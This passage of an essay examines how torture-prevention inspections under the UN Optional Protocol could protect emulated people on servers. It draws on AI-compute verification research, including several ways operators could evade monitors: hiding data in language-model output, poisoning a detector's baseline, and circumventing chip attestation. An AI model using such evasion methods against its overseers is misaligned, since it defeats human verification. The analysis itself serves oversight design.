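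The risk of reprisal is greater for a resident who runs at about 1,000 times human speed. If the visitors returned the next day, the resident would have spent two years and nine months under the host's control, and if they returned after a month, 82 years. Protection therefore has to be in place when the interview ends. The visitors could offer every interviewee an immediate transfer to another host, which would have to be voluntary because a forced transfer can itself be a reprisal. They could also keep an encrypted snapshot of each person who consented, so that the person could be restored and testify if the host deleted them. A snapshot might deter a host that wanted to get rid of a witness, but not one that wanted revenge.

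The same articles protect the firm's employees. An engineer may be the only person who knows what an unlabelled command does. Because the manual includes civil liability among the forbidden sanctions, the firm should not be able to sue an engineer for explaining the command to the visitors.

### When the data is the person

The treaty lets visitors collect almost any information but restricts what they may reveal. They may read prisoners' medical files, for example, but need the person's express consent to publish personal data. Article 21 makes the confidential information that national mechanisms collect privileged. The manual says states should amend their privacy laws where necessary, so that officials can't use them as an excuse to withhold files.

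That division works less well for emulated persons. A prisoner's file describes the prisoner, and if a visitor loses it, the result is embarrassment or perhaps danger. A sufficiently complete record of an emulated person is a snapshot, from which anyone with the necessary hardware could start an instance and do whatever they liked to it. The risk begins when the visitors make the copy, before anyone publishes anything.

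The Subcommittee's 2015 guidelines on photography are a better model. They allow delegations to photograph a place only if the picture is essential to the report, and a person only with that person's express consent. Visitors to a server should likewise examine snapshots on the premises and take one away only if the person agrees and there is no other way to protect that person. For most purposes they would need only totals, such as how many pauses and edits the host made in a month. Under the manual, national mechanisms may publish statistics and properly anonymized information without anyone's consent.

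Nobody can ask a snapshot for consent without starting it. Suppose also that two instances remember the same humiliating interrogation from before the host copied them, and one wants the visitors to publish the story but the other doesn't. They have equal claims to the memory, and any account that identified one would identify the other. The treaty refers to "the person concerned", as if there were only one. The cautious course is to publish only what both accept, but one instance could then silence the other, and the host would have a motive to create a copy that would refuse, or edit an existing one so that it would.

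### Trade secrets and other objections

Article 14(2) allows a government to postpone a Subcommittee visit for a short list of emergencies, such as a riot or a threat to national defence. The objection must concern a particular place, not the whole programme, and a declared state of emergency is not enough by itself. The manual compares this with the older European convention, which also allows governments to cite a detainee's medical condition or an urgent interrogation, two grounds that the Optional Protocol leaves out.

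Some governments have turned visitors away regardless. UN Geneva (2023) reported that the Subcommittee suspended its visit to Australia in October 2022 for lack of cooperation. According to the Human Rights Law Centre's *Joint statement of concern regarding suspension of UN Subcommittee on Torture visit* (2022), the authorities had refused access to detention facilities in New South Wales and to inpatient units in Queensland, and had withheld information and documents. The Subcommittee also had to suspend a visit to Rwanda.

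The firm would probably object on commercial grounds, since its emulation software might be worth billions and the management console would reveal to a competitor how it worked. But trade secrecy is not among the grounds for objection listed in Article 14(2). Those grounds must also be urgent and "temporarily" prevent a visit, but the need to protect a trade secret is ongoing. The UN Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture makes no exception for valuable technology when it requires private operators to admit visitors, and if it did, hosts would claim trade secrets to avoid visits.

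The worry is still reasonable, and the residents may share it. Bostrom and Shulman point out that a group of copies might earn its living from the intellectual property in its members' minds. A leak could ruin them along with the firm. But secrecy is a reason to control who the visitors are and how they handle information, and the treaty already allows this. Subcommittee members and the experts who accompany them must keep the Subcommittee's work confidential, even after their terms end. Under Article 13(3), a government may reject an expert, and the Subcommittee must then propose another. The firm could therefore ask its government to exclude an engineer who had worked for a rival. Visitors could read source code on the firm's screens without copying it. They might also use Bostrom and Shulman's digital inspector, which would forget the code afterwards.

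A determined government could present the firm's secrets as a matter of national defence, particularly if some of the residents worked for the army. That argument might justify a delay during an actual attack on the servers, but not a permanent exclusion, because the government would have to admit the visitors once the emergency ended. The residents would experience a week's delay as 19 years.

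## Surprise visits when people can be paused, moved or deleted

The right to enter every room does little good if the host has time to hide mistreatment before inspectors arrive. In prisons, surprise solves much of this problem. Under HM Inspectorate of Prisons' *Inspection framework* (2025), a prison gets no more than 30 minutes' notice of an unannounced inspection, and inspectors go to every area soon after they arrive. Staff can do some cleaning in half an hour, but bruises take longer to fade, so the inspectors see something close to an ordinary day. Surprise also helps between visits, because a governor who doesn't know the date of the next one has to be ready every day. The Inspectorate deliberately keeps its timing unpredictable, though it inspects every prison at least once every five years and most every two to three years.

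### How far the treaty secures surprise

The treaty gives surprise visits only limited support. In the Foreign and Commonwealth Office printing, none of the articles on visits contains the word "unannounced". Article 13(2) weighs against surprise, since it requires the Subcommittee to notify governments of its programme so that they can make practical arrangements. But Article 14(1)(e) lets the delegation choose which places to see, so a government learns that visitors are coming to the country but not which places they will inspect.

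That is reasonable protection in a country with a hundred prisons. If the firm is the country's only host, the notice reveals much more, because a delegation interested in emulated persons could visit only that firm.

National mechanisms can make surprise visits more easily than the Subcommittee can. They are based in the country and have no duty to notify anyone of a programme, and Article 20(e) gives them the same freedom to choose which places they visit. The UK National Preventive Mechanism tells the public that a state that ratifies the treaty consents to "regular, unannounced visits", but the treaty does not use the word "unannounced". A government could therefore argue that it promised access but never agreed to surprise visits. The best answer is that the freedom to choose a place means little if its staff then have a week to prepare.

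British practice is clearer. According to the Ministry of Justice (2025), the Chief Inspector decides whether to announce an inspection, and HM Inspectorate of Prisons states on its website that no establishment can refuse its inspectors entry. A law on emulated persons should copy both rules and include the word "unannounced".

### Half an hour at the gate

If the guard at the firm's gate takes 30 minutes to check the visitors' passes, about 21 days go by for residents running at 1,000 times human speed. The staff could end a punishment, restore someone's comforts and give them about three weeks to recover while the visitors are still at the gate.

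For the residents, the intervals between visits grow by the same factor. A yearly visit would come once in 1,000 years of subjective time, and a visit every five years, the British minimum, once in 5,000. To see inspectors as often as most British prisoners do, the residents would need a visit every 18 to 26 hours of real time. The two weeks that the Inspectorate normally spends on a prison would last 38 years for them.

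Slowing the residents to human speed would remove the distortion at the gate, but only if the host did it promptly. The visitors could instead have their own switch and use it from their office before they set out. A two-hour drive would then last two hours for the residents instead of 83 days. But the staff would notice the change and have two hours' warning, and some of the things they might do are instantaneous.

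### Evacuation is slow, deletion is instant

Moving people out would be difficult. A one-petabyte snapshot, the low end of the estimate for one person, takes about 5.6 hours to copy over a connection of 400 gigabits a second. In the half hour that inspectors wait at the gate, the firm could send about 9% of that snapshot.

Deleting someone is much easier than moving them. A careful firm would keep its snapshots encrypted, so destroying the only copy of the key would instantly make the whole petabyte unreadable. A running instance is even easier to delete, because it is lost when the memory loses power. MacDermot's argument that a government could not obstruct the visitors without their noticing therefore holds for evacuation but not for deletion.

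A firm that deletes its residents loses whatever they earn, so it is unlikely to delete all 10,000 to avoid embarrassment. But it might delete three whom it had been tormenting, particularly if it could restore them from snapshots taken before the torment began.

The visiting body could make deletion slow again by holding a spare copy of every key. The firm would then have to overwrite the data itself, which takes roughly 22 hours for a 20-terabyte disk. A thief who stole the keys from the visitors would still need the snapshots. The visitors would have to check occasionally that their keys opened the files, and they could not recover anything a resident had lived through since the last snapshot. With nightly snapshots, that could be more than two years of subjective time.

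Competition authorities already deal with suspects who can delete evidence in a second. European Commission officials arrive without warning when they search a company for signs of a cartel. Early in the search, they may ask the IT staff to block certain email accounts and disconnect computers from the network. The Commission can fine a company up to 1% of its turnover for obstruction. In 2024 it fined International Flavors & Fragrances €15.9 million because a senior employee had deleted WhatsApp messages to a competitor during a search.

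Visitors to a server could borrow the practice of freezing evidence before inspecting it. They should block the commands for deleting and editing people but leave the residents running, because pausing 10,000 people without asking them is one of the abuses the visits are meant to prevent. Fines for deleting evidence are a weaker model, since a deleted message usually survives on the other person's phone, but nobody outside the building may have known that a deleted copy of a resident existed.

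### What weapons inspectors can count

Weapons inspectors often give much more warning than prison inspectors. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state may demand a challenge inspection of a suspicious site in another member state, with as little as 12 hours' notice before the team lands. Those 12 hours would be 500 days for the firm's residents. The notice is acceptable for chemical weapons because a factory takes longer than that to dismantle and leaves residues behind.

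Inspectors can use devices to monitor a site between visits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) collects precedents for such monitoring, for use in a draft treaty that would stop the development of AI far more capable than humans. One precedent is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. It has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and over 23,000 seals on equipment and containers. An inspector who arrives months later can see from the seals whether anyone has opened a container.

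Nuclear inspectors also have the advantage that plutonium can't be copied. If the books show eight kilograms and the vault holds seven, somebody has to explain the missing kilogram. A host can copy a resident and leave the original where she was, so a head count that matches the records proves little. But the host can't copy its chips, so most proposals for checking on data centers start with the hardware.

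### Registers of chips

These proposals come from research on how countries could verify each other's compliance with AI agreements. The researchers want to know whether a data center is doing only what its owner has declared, and the visitors have a similar aim. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) found that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately, but that the vast majority of the approaches they reviewed needed years of research first. They added that physical access can often make up for missing technology. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) listed ten methods, from satellite images to chips that report their own location. They judged none foolproof but hoped that the strengths of some would cover the weaknesses of others.

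The draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues would require governments to register every cluster with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s, an Nvidia chip widely used for AI. A set of 16 cost about $500,000 in 2025. The register would list the chips' location, type and serial numbers, and governments would update it at least every 90 days. They would also give 14 days' notice before anyone moved a chip. The firm's residents would experience 90 days as 246 years, but this matters less than it seems because the chips age at the ordinary rate and have to travel by lorry.

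A register like this would cover even very small hosts. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, and one emulated person needs roughly 780 to 2,300 times as much. The draft also has a rule worth copying for snapshots, which is that a broken chip counts as working until inspectors have overseen its destruction. Applied to people, this rule would keep a resident in the host's records until the visitors had confirmed that the deletion was genuine and, where the resident had asked for it, voluntary.

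The weak point of surprise visits is unregistered hardware. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals and concluded that monitoring known sites stays feasible as the sites get smaller, but finding hidden ones does not. Satellites reliably find facilities that draw more than ten megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Holding one person entirely in the memory of such chips would take at least 12,500 of them, so today satellites might detect a facility holding even a single victim. But 500 to 1,500 ordinary servers could hold the same data and would draw much less power, and better hardware would make the facility smaller still.

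### Doors and cables

Once the visitors know where the chips are, they can watch the exits. The United States and the Soviet Union did this under their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Inspectors stood outside former missile factories, which they could not enter, and could weigh and sometimes x-ray any departing vehicle large enough to hold a missile. Inspectors at a data center would have to look for much smaller cargo, since a one-petabyte snapshot fits on 50 disks.

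The other way out is through the network. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a device that would sit on every cable between a data center and the outside world. It would work as follows:

1. The device calculates a digest of all the data that passes through and sends only the digests to the inspectors.
2. The operator has to keep the original data.
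3. The inspectors later pick some digests, and the operator must produce data that matches them.
4. A secure facility checks the data without showing it to the inspectors.

Optical splitters would let each side monitor the other's equipment, so neither would have to trust the other's processors. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a few months' work by a small team of engineers, but nobody has tested the whole system yet. The system also depends on someone guarding the building against other ways of getting data out.

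The device would be very good at stopping an operator from secretly moving emulated people out. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that an operator with 200,000 AI chips might still hide about 40 megabits a second in its language models' output, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte AI model in under three days. A one-petabyte snapshot would take more than six years at that rate.

But monitoring the data that leaves a building does little to prevent cruelty inside. Someone cheating on an AI agreement has little use for a secret computation until the results get out. A sadist may not want anything to leave, and an interrogator may want only a name or a password, which is far too short for this kind of monitoring to stop reliably.

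### Electricity

The visitors could check what the chips are doing by measuring how much electricity the chips use. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor to the power supply of a single AI chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current. A detector trained only on the declared work flagged anything that looked different. Kimpson then hid bursts of AI training among the declared work. The detector caught all 188 of the bursts that counted towards the score, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

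Three seconds is 50 minutes for one of the firm's residents, which is far better than an annual visit. False alarms would be a nuisance, since 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 an hour at that rate. A more serious problem is that the method might not detect mistreatment at all. Training an AI model and running one are different computations with different rhythms, but a terrified resident and a contented one run on the same software with the same simulated neurons, and nobody knows whether the difference would show in the current. The sensors would be more likely to reveal that the firm had changed the residents' speed or was running more people than it had declared.

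Kimpson also found that the detector could fail silently if the operator did forbidden work while the inspectors were recording the "normal" pattern. A host that mistreated people during the recording could likewise cause the detector to classify mistreatment as normal. For some failures, Kimpson proposes running a little work that the inspectors know to be forbidden and checking that the alarm goes off. Doing this with AI training uses some electricity, but testing a torture detector this way would require torturing a person.

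Inspectors could also use the sensors to add up all the work the chips have done and compare it with the work the operator has declared. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, think this suits agreements that can tolerate a small fraction of undeclared computing. An undeclared 1% might not matter in an agreement on training large AI models, but in the firm's building it could be running 100 people. The two totals would also match if the firm mistreated only residents it had declared.

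### Attestation and logs

*Beyond Training* (2026) distinguishes monitoring, which gives a regulator a report of what happened, from verification, which shows that the report is true. Attestation is a form of verification in which the chip calculates a digest of the software it has loaded and signs the digest with a key that the operator is not supposed to be able to read. The visitors compare this digest with that of a version their engineers have examined. If the two match, the firm is running the emulation software it showed them, not a version with extra functions.

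Visitors who relied on attestation would still have to trust the chip's manufacturer. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) says that attestation "moves the trust question rather than dissolving it". Baker and colleagues report that researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken the security features of leading companies' chips, and expect that a determined state could circumvent attestation on current AI chips.

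Even perfect attestation would identify only the program. The same approved program can put a resident in a garden or in a fire, depending on its commands, so the visitors also need a record of those commands.

*AI Identity* (2026) describes a suitable kind of log, in which each entry contains a digest of the one before, so anyone who alters an old entry has to rewrite every later one. The firm could still revise whatever it had written since it last sent the visitors a digest. If an emulated person runs at a thousand times normal speed, sending a digest every minute would leave almost 17 hours of that person's subjective time open to revision, and sending one every second would leave about 17 minutes.

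Baker and colleagues suggest chips that start only with approved system software, which would record every task whether or not the operator wanted it to. Attestation would show that this software was running, and the logs would show what it had recorded.

Some of these methods could work much sooner than others. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 mechanisms on a scale from deployable now to speculative. Cloud companies' own billing and usage records were rated deployable now. Meters built into chips to count their operations still needed research, and Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop them and another four years for the new chips to become common.

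Ansari also argues that inspectors' equipment need only reveal tampering, not prevent it. Nuclear inspectors work to this standard, which makes sense when governments have time to respond to a broken seal before anyone can build a bomb. But if visitors took a month to discover a broken seal at the firm, its residents would have lived 82 years without protection. The devices would have to raise the alarm immediately, and somebody would have to be close enough to respond.

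### Inspectors who stay

The simplest way to avoid delays at the gate is to station inspectors on site permanently. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues note that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission places two resident inspectors in every commercial nuclear power plant, and that American slaughterhouses can't operate without a government inspector on site. They don't think remote monitoring is secure enough yet, so their proposed treaty would initially give inspectors continuous access to AI chips.

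A resident inspector at the firm could investigate an alarm within minutes and would be available to employees who wanted to report something. Baker and colleagues recommend regular contact in person for that reason, and note that whistleblowing programmes need little new technology. They also warn that how well these programmes work depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. A data center needs few staff, and perhaps only two or three would know what happened to a particular emulated person.

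Residents would still experience long gaps in coverage under this arrangement. If an inspector took five minutes to answer a message, the resident would wait three and a half subjective days. If the inspector worked eight hours a day, residents would then go almost two subjective years with nobody on duty. The post would need several people working in shifts, and they would have to avoid growing too close to the staff. An inspector who eats lunch with the staff every day for years may find it harder to write a damning report about them than a stranger who leaves after a fortnight.

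### What 300 checks can find

The visitors could not examine everybody, however they got in. British prison inspectors give a confidential questionnaire to a random selection of prisoners from every wing. Random selection lets visitors calculate how likely they are to find a victim.

Suppose the visitors pick 300 of the firm's 10,000 residents at random and examine each one so thoroughly that they always recognise mistreatment. Each victim has a 3% chance of being in the sample. If there are 100 victims, the probability of missing them all is about 0.97^100, or 5%, so the visitors have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If there are only three victims, the probability of missing them all is about 0.97^3, or 91%, so the visitors will probably leave without finding any mistreatment.

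| Residents mistreated | Chance that 300 checks find at least one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% | 294 |
| 30 | 60% | about 950 |
| 10 | 26% | about 2,600 |
| 3 | 9% | about 6,300 |
| 1 | 3% | 9,500 |

Sampling is therefore likely to detect widespread mistreatment but likely to miss the mistreatment of a few people. If the visitors recognised only half of the victims they examined, the chance of finding at least one would fall from 95% to about 78% with 100 victims, and from 9% to about 4% with three. The calculation also covers only people on the register. Undeclared instances cannot be selected, so the visitors need an independent count of the chips and the computing work they do before drawing names.

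Cankaya and colleagues use almost the same formula for network records. They calculate that 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of exposing an operator who has falsified one record in 1,000, however many records there are. But a week of torture might take up only one entry in a billion, and the same number of checks would almost certainly miss it.

Repeating the draw would help. If the firm kept mistreating the same three people and the visitors took a fresh sample of 300 every day, they would need 33 days to reach a 95% chance of finding one of them. By then, the victims would have suffered for 90 subjective years. With a fresh sample every hour, it would take 33 hours, or nearly four subjective years. No team could interview 300 people an hour, but software might be able to check their logs.

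The visitors could also ask each resident about others. In a prison, one frank prisoner may know what happens to everyone on the landing, so interviewing a sample of 300 can reveal how many more people are treated. The firm could prevent this by keeping its victims alone. The visitors should therefore give priority to residents who have been isolated for long periods, edited frequently or paused without explanation. They should spend part of their time on these residents and the rest on residents chosen at random.

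### Whether constant monitoring is still a visit

Prison visitors look around, talk to people and leave. A government might object to a sensor on a power cable, saying it had agreed to visits and not to permanent surveillance of its industry.

The text gives the objection some support. Article 1 refers to "regular visits". Article 13 requires at least two members of the Subcommittee to conduct each visit, and allows the Subcommittee to propose "a short follow-up visit". This language suggests separate events with people present, and the Subcommittee would find it hard to argue that a device meets the two-member requirement.

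National mechanisms have a better case for a continuous feed. Article 19 gives them "at a minimum" the power to "regularly examine" how detainees are treated, and doesn't mention visits. Article 20 gives them access to all information about that treatment, with no limit on how often they may ask. If a mechanism may demand the log every morning, it is hard to see why it couldn't receive updates every second. The feed is easier to justify as access to information than as a visit that never ends, though a national law requiring it would be safer than relying on either argument.

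The residents might also object, because they would live under observation for 1,000 years in every calendar year, whereas prisoners can count on visitors to leave. Baker and colleagues worry that verification could expose sensitive information and concentrate power, and a complete feed from 10,000 minds would do both to an extreme degree. The feed should therefore cover what the host does to people, such as pausing, copying, editing and deleting them, but not what they say or think.

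Monitoring limited in this way would miss a great deal. For example, it could show that the firm had kept someone alone for a subjective decade, but not whether she had asked to be alone. Inspectors would still have to interview her, preferably during an unannounced visit.

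## What an inspection would reveal and what it would miss

Inside the firm's building, the visitors could examine the electricity and chip activity, the logs, the simulated surroundings, the state of each emulated brain, and what the residents say about their own lives. Looking deeper can tell them more about what someone is going through, but the evidence also becomes harder to interpret and more intrusive to collect. The visitors need much less evidence than a prosecutor would. If the logs show that residents often spend years alone, the visitors can recommend a limit on isolation without proving who ordered it or why.

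### What the machines give away

A power sensor can show that a machine is working hard, but not that it is running a person. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, brain modellers have moved from specialised supercomputers to graphics processors, which AI companies also use. For brains the size of a mammal's, the main bottlenecks are memory and the connections between chips, which also constrain large AI models. A hall full of these processors might be running 10,000 people, training a language model, or testing epilepsy drugs on a simplified brain that isn't modelled on any particular person. Nor can the sensor distinguish an emulation from an imitation, because the two differ in how they produce their results and the sensor measures only how much work the chips do.

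How much the current reveals would also depend on the software. If the software updates every neuron at every time step, a sleeping brain and a terrified one use about the same amount of electricity. If it computes only when a neuron fires, a busier brain uses more, and a resident running at 1,000 times human speed might produce a faint rhythm of sleep and waking every 86 seconds. But each resident accounts for only a ten-thousandth of the firm's computing, so the visitors would need a sensor on every machine to notice the rhythm. Even then, they couldn't tell whether a burst of activity came from terror, a party or a difficult sum.

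The logs are more informative because they record what the host did to a particular person, though not whether she asked for it. The firm also chooses the names of its commands, so inspectors may need an engineer to explain what an entry such as "recalibrate" means.

The settings of the simulated surroundings show whether a room was dark, whether its door opened and what signals reached the resident's senses. Visitors could compare these conditions with minimum standards for prisons. But a video game character's room can have the same settings, so they don't show that the room holds a person. To establish that, visitors would have to examine the brain model and trace it back to a scan of a human being.

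### Computing on encrypted data

A host could hide all but the outermost layer with *homomorphic encryption*, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting it. For example, the computer could add two encrypted numbers to get an encrypted sum. Craig Gentry discovered the first method for arbitrary computations in 2009. *Representation biases* (2025) explains that every step produces a new encrypted state, which someone with the key could decrypt to get the original computation's state at that step.

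In *Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?*, Aaronson describes a thought experiment by Andy Drucker. Someone encrypts a simulation of your brain, runs it while it is still encrypted, and hides the only key in another galaxy. To everyone in our galaxy, the computer appears to be shuffling random strings. Aaronson asks whether it would still be producing your consciousness, and leaves the question open.

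jessicata (2025), in *Homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications*, argues that it probably would. The argument assumes that an ordinary computer running a brain emulation can be conscious, and then proceeds as follows:

1. Encrypting the emulation while the key lies beside the computer makes no difference to its consciousness, since the encryption is only an extra layer of software.
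2. Moving the key a centimetre further away makes no difference either, and the same is true of every further centimetre, up to a distance of a light-year.
3. Destroying a key that far away makes no difference, because nothing that happens there can affect the computer in the meantime.
4. The encrypted emulation is therefore conscious even if no key exists.

A critic could reject the starting assumption, or accept that computers can be conscious but argue that encryption disrupts whatever organisation consciousness needs. The later steps are harder to reject, because the critic would have to explain how a distant key could switch a mind on and off without changing anything the computer does. jessicata also imagines an employer who encrypts emulated workers so that the work gets done without anyone experiencing it. The firm might likewise tell its visitors that its encrypted workers experience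 nothing. But if the decrypted results include a worker's essay about being bored, it is hard to believe that nobody was bored.

Inspectors who seized an encrypted server could count its chips, measure its electricity use and record how much data went in and out. Without the key, they could not tell whether it was running an emulated person or payroll software, or whether that person was experiencing a garden or a fire. More computing power would not help in practice if the encryption is as strong as cryptographers believe, though nobody has proved that it is.

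Encryption would be expensive for the host. *Secure homes for digital people*, an essay on protecting emulated people by cryptographic means, guesses that homomorphic encryption might eventually slow a computation by a factor of 100 to 1,000. On the firm's present hardware, its residents would drop from 1,000 times human speed to between one and ten times, and the firm would lose at least 99% of their work. A company would rarely accept that loss to hide ordinary bad conditions, but an intelligence service with a single prisoner might. The essay also says that better methods might bring the slowdown close to a factor of two.

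The visitors' best response is to ask for the decryption key. An interrogator needs it to read the answers and a sadist needs it to watch, so a host that gets anything out of an encrypted emulation must have access to it. A licence could require the host to produce the key, and a refusal would be a good reason to suspend the licence even though the visitors had learned nothing about the emulated person.

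A complete ban on encryption would go too far, because encryption might be the residents' best protection against their hosts. *Secure homes for digital people* proposes to seal a person and a comfortable virtual home inside a scrambled program that the host can run but not read or alter. The person would decide what they see and hear, and could pause whenever they liked. This needs *obfuscation*, an even stronger technique than homomorphic encryption. Obfuscation currently slows a program by a factor of about ten billion, so one second of subjective time would take the firm's hardware nearly four months.

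From the outside, a sealed home and a sealed torture chamber would look the same. The visitors would therefore want someone independent to check the program before it was sealed and confirm that no unprotected snapshots remained. The visitors could then send messages to the person inside, who would be free to answer or ignore them.

### Ill-treatment without a body

Visitors who can read the host's settings still need to know which ones matter, and the bruises and burns that doctors look for in prisons won't help them with this. The most useful source is the UN Human Rights Council's report *Torture and other cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment or punishment* (2020). In it, Nils Melzer, then the UN's Special Rapporteur on torture, defines psychological torture as deliberately inflicting severe mental suffering, for a purpose such as coercion or punishment, without using severe physical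 pain. He lists six basic psychological needs that its methods attack. The table gives some of his examples and adds possible equivalents for an emulated person.

| Need | Examples from human detention | Possible equivalents on a server |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Threats, mock executions | Threats of deletion, or of tormenting copies |
| Self-determination | Erratic meals and sleep, contradictory rules | Unexplained pauses, or sudden changes to the room or the resident's simulated body |
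| Dignity and identity | Constant surveillance, humiliation | Reading thoughts, showing private memories to others |
| Environmental orientation | Hoods, earmuffs, constant light or noise | Cutting off the senses or flooding them, hiding the date |
| Social and emotional rapport | Solitary confinement, betrayal by a confidant | Blocking messages, replacing a friend with an actor |
| Communal trust | Arbitrary detention with no working remedy | Complaints that disappear, along with the memory of making them |

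Some existing limits correspond to settings that visitors could check. International standards define solitary confinement as 22 hours or more a day without meaningful human contact, and Melzer notes that they treat more than 15 consecutive days of it as torture or ill-treatment. A resident running at 1,000 times human speed would experience 15 days in less than 22 minutes. A UN declaration also forbids depriving detainees of their "awareness of place and the passing of time". A host could come close to breaking that rule by secretly changing a resident's speed.

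Checking the settings one at a time would miss a good deal of mistreatment. Melzer emphasises that victims usually face a combination of pressures, which he calls a "torturous environment". Any one of them might be harmless alone or for a short time. Suppose the firm delays a resident's letters by a day, keeps changing her bedtime, leaves the lights on, pauses her twice a week without explanation and lets her overhear that it has deleted a neighbour. A search of the logs for forbidden commands might find none. The visitors should therefore reconstruct whole weeks in the lives of particular residents and ask what it would be like to live through those events in order. Each week takes up about ten minutes of the log.

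Inspectors would also have to allow for differences between people. Melzer notes that a threat of overnight detention might coerce a child but would hardly trouble a hardened offender. Similarly, a week without messages might suit someone who prefers solitude but devastate someone whose only friend was about to move to another host.

The visitors don't have to measure the suffering itself, which helps because Melzer thinks that objective measurement of pain faces "insurmountable difficulties" and that mental suffering is harder still to measure. He distinguishes torture from other ill-treatment by the perpetrator's purpose and intention and the victim's powerlessness. Almost every emulated person is powerless against a host that refuses to let them leave. The visitors may never learn the host's purpose, but they could still recommend that it stop blocking letters.

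Melzer goes further and argues that objectively inflicted mental harm can be enough even if the victim experiences no suffering. Otherwise, he points out, a torturer could escape the definition by drugging or hypnotising the victim. He was writing about human beings, and his report doesn't bind governments. But visitors could use his argument against a host that edited residents so that they no longer minded what it did to them.

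### Looking for pain in the brain

An emulated brain is far easier to measure than a living one, because the host can read out the activity of every simulated neuron. A functional MRI scan of a living brain records only changes in blood flow, averaged over many thousands of neurons. It is unclear whether anybody could recognise suffering in the emulation's more detailed record.

In the best-known attempt to detect pain from human brain activity, published in 2013, the neuroscientist Tor Wager and colleagues identified a pattern they called a neurologic signature of physical pain. They scanned the brains of 114 volunteers across four studies, mostly while applying heat to the skin. In the first study, the signature missed no more than 6% of the cases of painful heat and wrongly flagged no more than 6% of the cases of harmless warmth. An opioid painkiller weakened the signal, as one would expect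 if the signature tracked pain.

It did less well with people looking at a photograph of a former partner who had recently left them. When the researchers tried to tell physical pain from this social pain, sensitivity fell to 85% and specificity to 73%. For an inspector, the more basic problem is that even a perfect detector of physical pain would miss social pain, along with most of the methods on Melzer's list.

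Pain and suffering can also occur separately. People with pain asymbolia can feel and locate a pain without finding it unpleasant, while a bereaved person may suffer terribly without physical pain. A host might reproduce either effect by editing an emulation. It could also move the unpleasantness to a different set of neurons, where a detector trained on ordinary human brains would miss it.

Even so, an imperfect detector could save the visitors a lot of work. Suppose it had a sensitivity and specificity of 94% for the firm's residents, and the firm was hurting three of the 10,000. The detector would probably flag all three victims, along with about 600 people who were fine. About 199 in every 200 alarms would be false, so an alarm would be useless as evidence against the firm. But if the visitors had time to examine 300 people thoroughly, they would have about an 85% chance of finding at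 least one victim if they chose from the flagged residents, compared with 9% if they chose from everyone. This assumes that the firm is hurting the victims physically while the detector is running.

### Access, Monitor, Prevent

A detector trained on human brains is useful only if an emulated person in the same state feels roughly what a human being would. Saad (2023), in *Digital Suffering*, presents a strategy, developed with the philosopher Adam Bradley, that tries to justify this step without first settling what consciousness is. They call it Access, Monitor, Prevent:

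- *Access*: create an advanced digital mind only if there is a way to know what its experiences are like.
- *Monitor*: keep track of its functional states, meaning what its parts do and how they affect one another.
- *Prevent*: stop it from entering states that mark suffering in human beings.

Access depends on a thought experiment that the philosopher David Chalmers calls "dancing qualia" (*qualia* are the felt qualities of experience, such as what it is like to see red). In it, surgeons replace your neurons one at a time with chips that do exactly the same job, while you look at a red apple, until your brain is entirely silicon. If your experience of the apple were then very different, say green, a large change must have occurred somewhere along the way. The surgeons could find that point and switch you back and forth across it. The apple would look red, then green, then red again, but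 because the chips do everything the neurons did, you would keep saying that nothing had changed.

Saad and Bradley turn the story into an argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. A chain of small replacements, each of which preserves how the brain functions, could connect the digital mind to a normally functioning human being.
2. The digital mind functions normally too.
3. If its experiences were very different from the human's, some normally functioning mind in the chain could undergo huge changes of experience without noticing them.
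4. It is implausible that a normally functioning mind could fail to notice such changes.
5. So if the digital mind is conscious, its experiences are probably similar to the human's.

The chain only has to be possible under the laws of nature, with no step replacing more than a tenth of the system.

The first premise is uncertain because chips and living tissue might interfere with each other, much as a body may reject a healthy donated organ. Nobody could test the whole chain without first creating the minds whose experiences are in doubt, so the evidence would have to come from neuroscience and computer models. The chain also leads only to an emulation at ordinary speed, because a brain that is half tissue can't run at 1,000 times human speed. Applying the conclusion to the firm's residents, who do run that fast, requires assuming, as Bostrom and Shulman do, that speed makes no difference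 to the quality of an experience.

Critics are more likely to attack the claim that you would notice. Each chip is designed to pass on the same signals as the neuron it replaced, so you would say "red" whatever happened to your experience. Your failure to report a change is therefore weak evidence that nothing changed. Saad and Bradley answer that a mind so wrong about its own experience would be deeply irrational, and that it would be a strange coincidence if evolution had produced rational brains when equally functional but irrational ones were possible. They are relying on a judgment of plausibility that someone who already thinks silicon can't feel anything has little reason to share.

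The philosopher John Searle held such a view. *What Is It Like to Be a Brain Simulation?* (2014) recounts that the roboticist Hans Moravec thought gradual replacement would leave experience unchanged, whereas Searle expected it to fade away. *Replication Ethics* (2017) likewise points out that experience might depend on what a brain is made of as well as how it is organised. Aaronson explores, without endorsing, the possibility that a conscious system must continually amplify microscopic events in a way that nobody can undo or exactly copy. Software that a host can duplicate and rewind would probably fail that condition.

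*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) argues that calling something a simulation doesn't settle whether it is conscious. If consciousness depends on a certain causal organisation, and the computer has that organisation, a sceptic has to say what is missing. But the paper doesn't claim to show that consciousness does depend on organisation, so a sceptic can still dispute that premise.

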